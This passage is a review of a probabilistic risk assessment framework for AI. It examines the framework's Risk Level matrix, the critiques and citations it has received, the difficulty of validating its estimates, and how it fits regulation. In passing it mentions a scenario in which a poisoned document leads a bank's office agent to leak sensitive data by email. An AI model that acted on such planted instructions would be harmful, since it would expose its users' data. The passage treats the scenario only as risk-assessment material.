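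The Risk Level table sometimes gives a higher score to the scenario with fewer expected deaths. At the lower end of their bands, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths amounts to 350 expected deaths and scores RL 6, while a 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths amounts to 70 expected deaths and scores RL 7. Giving extra weight to catastrophes would not justify this ordering, because the scenario with the lower score is both the larger catastrophe and the one with more expected deaths.

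The reversal happens because one step up in severity multiplies the deaths by 20 to 143, while one step up in likelihood multiplies the chance by only ten. Over much of the table, either step raises the Risk Level by one, so moving up a step in severity and down a step in likelihood often leaves the score unchanged but increases the expected deaths. For the rarest global catastrophes, however, the table gives high scores relative to expected deaths. A 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths also scores RL 6, although it amounts to 5 expected deaths.

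If every risk sits at the bottom of its bands, the table ranks most of them correctly, and the largest error is the fivefold reversal above. The errors can be much larger when risks sit elsewhere in their bands. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that when both scales rise in steps of ten, risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell. In the cell for LL-5 and HSL-5, it varies by a factor of more than 1,400, from 350 expected deaths to about 500,000.

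Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, partly answers the critics. A matrix with logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it, separates very large risks from very small ones better than a matrix with linear scales. The framework has this advantage, and its ten Risk Levels allow finer distinctions than low, medium and high. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) gives a more practical defence. He discusses Cox's objections and accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings, but he still finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data.

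These replies support using the table to decide which scenarios deserve more study. They give less support to using it as a safety limit, though Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that Risk Levels could trigger mandatory safeguards or stop a system's release. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a matrix is too coarse to show whether a system meets a numerical risk requirement.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on Cox's critique and argues for fully quantitative assessment instead. Assessors who use the framework already do part of this, because they estimate probabilities and amounts of harm before converting them into levels. They could report the expected deaths or losses for each serious scenario, with a range, next to its Risk Level. Readers would then see the reversed pair and how widely risks vary within a cell, although the numbers would be no more accurate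 than the estimates behind them.

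## What the framework can deliver and how it has been received

Wisakanto and colleagues hope these scores can do more than rank scenarios. Their abstract offers "comparable, quantified absolute risk estimates for critical decisions". An absolute estimate covers the whole risk from a system, rather than the risk it adds to some baseline, and would let a regulator hold any two systems to the same limit. Their limitations section is more modest, describing estimates that are accurate to about an order of magnitude and may not be perfectly reproducible. The framework's usefulness therefore depends largely on which decisions can tolerate that much error.

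### Claims and concessions

The most practical claim Wisakanto and colleagues make is that the framework gives evidence from other methods a common format. A red team's success rate, a benchmark score or an argument from a safety case can each support the estimate for one step of a scenario. The framework can also help the other methods. If a company's safety case for the office agent relies on a filter that blocks sensitive data in outgoing email, the poisoned-document scenario gives the company a specific attack that the filter has to stop. Testing the filter also gives assessors a better estimate for that step. The safety case and the risk assessment would then rely on the same test, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

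Wisakanto and colleagues also expect the framework to help companies follow existing standards. The US standards agency NIST, for example, asks organisations to "map" and "measure" AI risks but gives few methods for doing so.

Some of the other proposed uses need more precision than the bands provide. The authors suggest that insurers could use the estimates to calculate premiums. A scenario at HSL-2 and LL-7 has a loss of between $200 million and $7 billion and a probability of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so its expected loss is anywhere from $2 million to $700 million. That range is far too wide for pricing a policy, and an insurer would need the assessors' original figures from the log.

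Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precision matters less for global catastrophes. If an outcome would kill 500 million people, a probability of 1 in 10,000 means 50,000 expected deaths and a probability of 1 in 100,000 means 5,000. Either is a reason to act. The argument is persuasive for deciding whether to take a risk seriously, but less persuasive for deciding how much to spend on it or whether to delay a release, because a tenfold difference in probability can change those decisions.

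Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to using the framework. People find it hard to tell one small probability from another, few have the right expertise, and estimating how harm spreads through society takes a lot of judgement. Developers of closed systems may withhold details that assessors need. A deep assessment can cost too much for a small organisation or take too long for an urgent decision, although the paper gives no figures for hours or money. Wisakanto and colleagues also accept that the method cannot guarantee safety or fully deal with risks that nobody has thought of.

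Wisakanto and colleagues add that the results depend on assessors who are competent, honest and free of conflicting incentives. This is awkward, because they criticise company safety frameworks for relying on internal evaluation, yet expect developers to use the workbook on their own systems. The log makes a biased assessment easier to catch, but only if someone outside the company can read it.

### How the authors rate PRA

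In Appendix A, Wisakanto and colleagues rate nine kinds of risk assessment as high, medium or low on nine criteria. They rate PRA high on seven, medium on fineness of detail and low on enforcing objectivity. Safety cases come next, with three high ratings. Only benchmarks with a private set of test questions get a high rating for enforcing objectivity.

Wisakanto and colleagues do not explain how they scored the methods. A legend defines the ratings as the degree to which a method meets each criterion, and the main text criticises the other methods but does not derive the ratings from those criticisms. The choice of criteria also favours PRA, the only method rated high on four of them. Two of those four concern the "societal threat surface", the authors' term for the pathways by which AI could harm society. They designed the framework to search that surface, so the high ratings mostly restate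 its aims. The low rating for objectivity is probably more informative, since the authors had no reason to understate it.

### Checking the estimates

In an established field, analysts can compare predictions with outcomes, as actuaries do when they check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that people who model catastrophic AI risks have no such records, because the catastrophes have not happened. The models are meant to help prevent these catastrophes, so modelers can't wait for one to happen to test their predictions.

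Small probabilities are even harder to check. Suppose assessors forecast 300 independent events and give each a 1 in 100 chance of happening within the year. If they are right, about 3 of the events will happen. If the true chance is 1 in 10, about 30 will, and the error will be obvious. But suppose they put each chance at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. There is still a 74% chance that none of the events will happen, compared with 97% if the assessors were right, so a year without any would be weak evidence of whether their estimate was correct.

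Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, who suggested some partial checks. One is to vary an input and see how much the result changes. Another is to test a single step of a scenario, for instance with a trial that measures how much an AI helps novice hackers.

Such checks are of limited use in the earlier scenario of the bank's office agent, because the step that is hardest to test affects the score more than the one that is easiest. The three steps had probabilities of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.05, which gave LL-6 and RL 5. A red team could measure the second probability, the chance that the agent acts on the poisoned document. If it were 0.6, the product would double to 0.0075, but the score would stay the same. Nobody can safely test the third, the chance that thieves then cause a loss of at least $7 billion. If it were 0.5, the product would be 0.0375 and the score would rise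 to RL 6.

Reproducibility is easier to study because researchers can measure it without a catastrophe occurring. They could give several teams the same system and compare the report cards, then give them the same written scenarios and compare the scores. If the cards differed but the scores agreed, the differences in the cards would come from how the teams searched for hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues say the workbook could support studies of consistency, but they do not report one.

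The workshop participants also warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, since any list of scenarios leaves some out. A lower bound can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The framework's results may not even be a lower bound, because teams adopt the highest well-justified estimate for each scenario, which can make the result too high even as missing scenarios make it too low. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a Risk Level as a pass mark.

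### Feedback and citations

The earliest reactions are those that Wisakanto and colleagues themselves report from several rounds of review by experts in established risk assessment and in fields where failures have severe consequences. The reviewers particularly liked the division of complex scenarios into steps, the documentation of uncertainty, and the tracing of pathways both forward and backward. They also thought that competence-incompetence analysis filled a gap, because existing approaches often focus on only one of the two.

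The reviewers asked for more detailed guidance on threat modeling, tools suited to particular aspects, and calibration exercises for assessors to do before an assessment. In a typical exercise, people give probabilities for questions with known answers and learn whether they are overconfident. These exercises would help most with the common events in a scenario, given the difficulty with rare ones described above. The authors summarise the reviewers' comments without publishing them, and do not say how many experts took part or how they chose them.

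Ziosi and colleagues discuss the framework in a wider review of AI risk management, but they do not evaluate how well it works. They describe it as a systematic method for identifying and analysing risks, and cite it among recent work that could tie capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards) more closely to actual harm. They also give aspect-oriented hazard analysis as an example of how to adapt older techniques to AI. Directly after that example, they list as an open problem how to identify risks that involve complex interactions or that nobody yet knows about, although identifying such risks is much of the taxonomy's purpose.

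Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic objection that established PRA methods have "limited utility" for the most advanced AI. Engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor or a rocket fails, but they cannot do this for a general-purpose system that works in open-ended settings. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the error, and the logic behind their decisions is opaque. Capabilities also improve quickly while attackers and defenders adapt to each other, so a risk model soon goes out of date.

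Wisakanto and colleagues largely agree with this. They compare the task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and they built the framework because the classical methods are inadequate. Jackson and colleagues accept that the adaptation helps and call the result "robust and defensible", crediting its structured search, causal pathways, banded estimates and written assumptions.

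These features answer some parts of the objection better than others. Bands and written assumptions help with imprecise numbers. A taxonomy can help assessors find failures they would otherwise have missed, but it cannot bound the failures that remain. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend reassessing fast-changing systems after a major update, when a new exploit is discovered or at scheduled intervals, which adds to the cost.

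The best reply is probably that an assessment can be useful without being complete. As Jackson and colleagues note, building a risk model clarifies assumptions, exposes gaps in the evidence and shows which steps a threat depends on before anyone estimates a probability. This is a good reason to use the framework to decide what to test and fix, but it does not justify treating a low Risk Level as proof that a system is safe to release.

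The praise in the workshop paper is not independent. Wisakanto is a co-author who reviewed and edited the text, and Mallah reviewed the manuscript. The first draft came mainly from Krystal Jackson, Malcolm Murray and Deepika Raman, who have worked on other methods. However, Wisakanto and colleagues thank Murray and Raman for feedback on the framework, along with Marta Ziosi, in a list of 37 people. Much of the published reaction therefore comes from a small circle of researchers who advise one another. Other researchers have used part of the framework. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* adopted its definition of risk pathway modeling but not its scoring.

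### A narrower method with explicit uncertainty

The workshop paper compares two leading proposals for modeling AI risk in numbers. Jackson and colleagues treat the framework as groundwork that both proposals could build on. One proposal uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a set limit. Murray and colleagues set out the other in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), and it is the method used for the nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks.

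| | The framework | Murray and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | Many, from across the taxonomy | A few representative ones |
| Starting point | The whole risk from the system | Past risk without AI, plus the AI's contribution |
| Estimates | Assessors' bands for likelihood and severity | Experts' estimates, linked to benchmark scores |
| Combination | The highest Risk Level | A simulation that carries uncertainty through every step |
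| Result | A Risk Level from 0 to 9 | For example, a range for expected damage per year |

Here is an invented example of the second approach. Without AI, 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain attack 4 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $4 million a year. With AI, 60 groups each make 5 attempts a year, succeed 3% of the time and cause $1.2 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10.8 million a year, of which AI accounts for $6.8 million. The total is 2.7 times as large, although none of the four numbers rose by more than half.

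Each of these numbers is uncertain, so Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the experts' estimates. A computer then draws a value for each number at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The same technique could improve the framework's treatment of uncertainty. The three-step scenario in the previous section could be at LL-5, LL-6 or LL-7, because each step is known only to within a factor of ten. If every value within a step's band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, there is a two-thirds chance that the scenario belongs at LL-6 and a one-sixth chance for each of the other levels. A reader would learn much more from these probabilities than from a single level.

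However, the assumption of independence matters a great deal. If an assessor who is too optimistic about one step is equally optimistic about the others, each of the three levels is equally likely. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

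Murray and colleagues have also experimented with using language models in place of human experts, who are scarce and expensive. Several workshop participants were wary of this. The models' estimates reflect their training data, and using AI systems to assess the dangers of AI is somewhat circular.

The framework estimates a system's total risk, while many developers report marginal risk, meaning the increase over a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues point out that when the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten models the risk is about 2.6 times as high. Estimating total risk avoids this problem, as does using a fixed baseline without AI. But as criminals adopt AI, it will become harder to estimate what attacks would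 look like without it.

A sensible plan would be to use the framework for a broad search and the slower method for the few scenarios that look worst. At the per-scenario cost of the cyber models, expert estimates for five scenarios would total $50,000 and would take eight weeks if done in parallel. The broad search would have to rank the risks well enough to pick out the right five.

### Fit with regulation

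The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Wisakanto and colleagues say their framework provides a basis for meeting several requirements in the Code's third draft, from March 2025. These requirements cover analyzing systemic risks, deciding whether to accept them, and reporting on the safety and security of models.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the final Code requires signatories to both estimate and model systemic risks. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modeling methods but does not define them, and there is no consensus yet on which methods qualify. The Code does not endorse the framework, but a developer could argue that the framework qualifies, and its written scenarios and causal pathways do resemble what the measure describes.

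California's SB 53 gives a more concrete test. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines catastrophic risk as covering events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both figures fall within HSL-2, which starts at 20 deaths or $200 million. A scenario scored HSL-3 or above for deaths or financial damage therefore involves enough harm to meet the law's threshold, but one scored HSL-2 could fall above or below it, so assessors would need to keep their original estimate of the harm.

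Regulators would also have to decide how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits differ by a factor of 100, while the range in the three-step scenario above spanned a factor of 1,000. An estimate with that much uncertainty could extend from below the lower limit to above the upper one, and a regulator would then need a rule about which end of the range to use.

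### The state of the project

The workbook is an early version, release 0.9.1-alpha, which Wisakanto and colleagues describe in their paper as undergoing initial user testing. PRA for AI's release table also gives this as the current version, but the table is undated and still lists the June 2025 update as expected, so it may be out of date. The planned updates include the lower levels of the taxonomy, calibration tables for capabilities and domain knowledge, more examples, and a detailed case study of a foundation model, the kind of general model that underlies many AI products.

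Two companion papers, which Wisakanto and colleagues list as forthcoming, matter for anyone who wants to check the method. *An Aspect-Oriented Taxonomy of AI Hazards* is meant to cover the theoretical basis of the taxonomy, and *Evaluating the Societal Threat Landscape* much of the theory of how harm spreads through society.

Wisakanto and colleagues also call for public assessments of leading developers' latest models, linked from each model's release documents and with as few redactions as possible. Their paper includes workbook excerpts and short examples but no completed assessment of a named model, and it names no developer or regulator that has used the framework.
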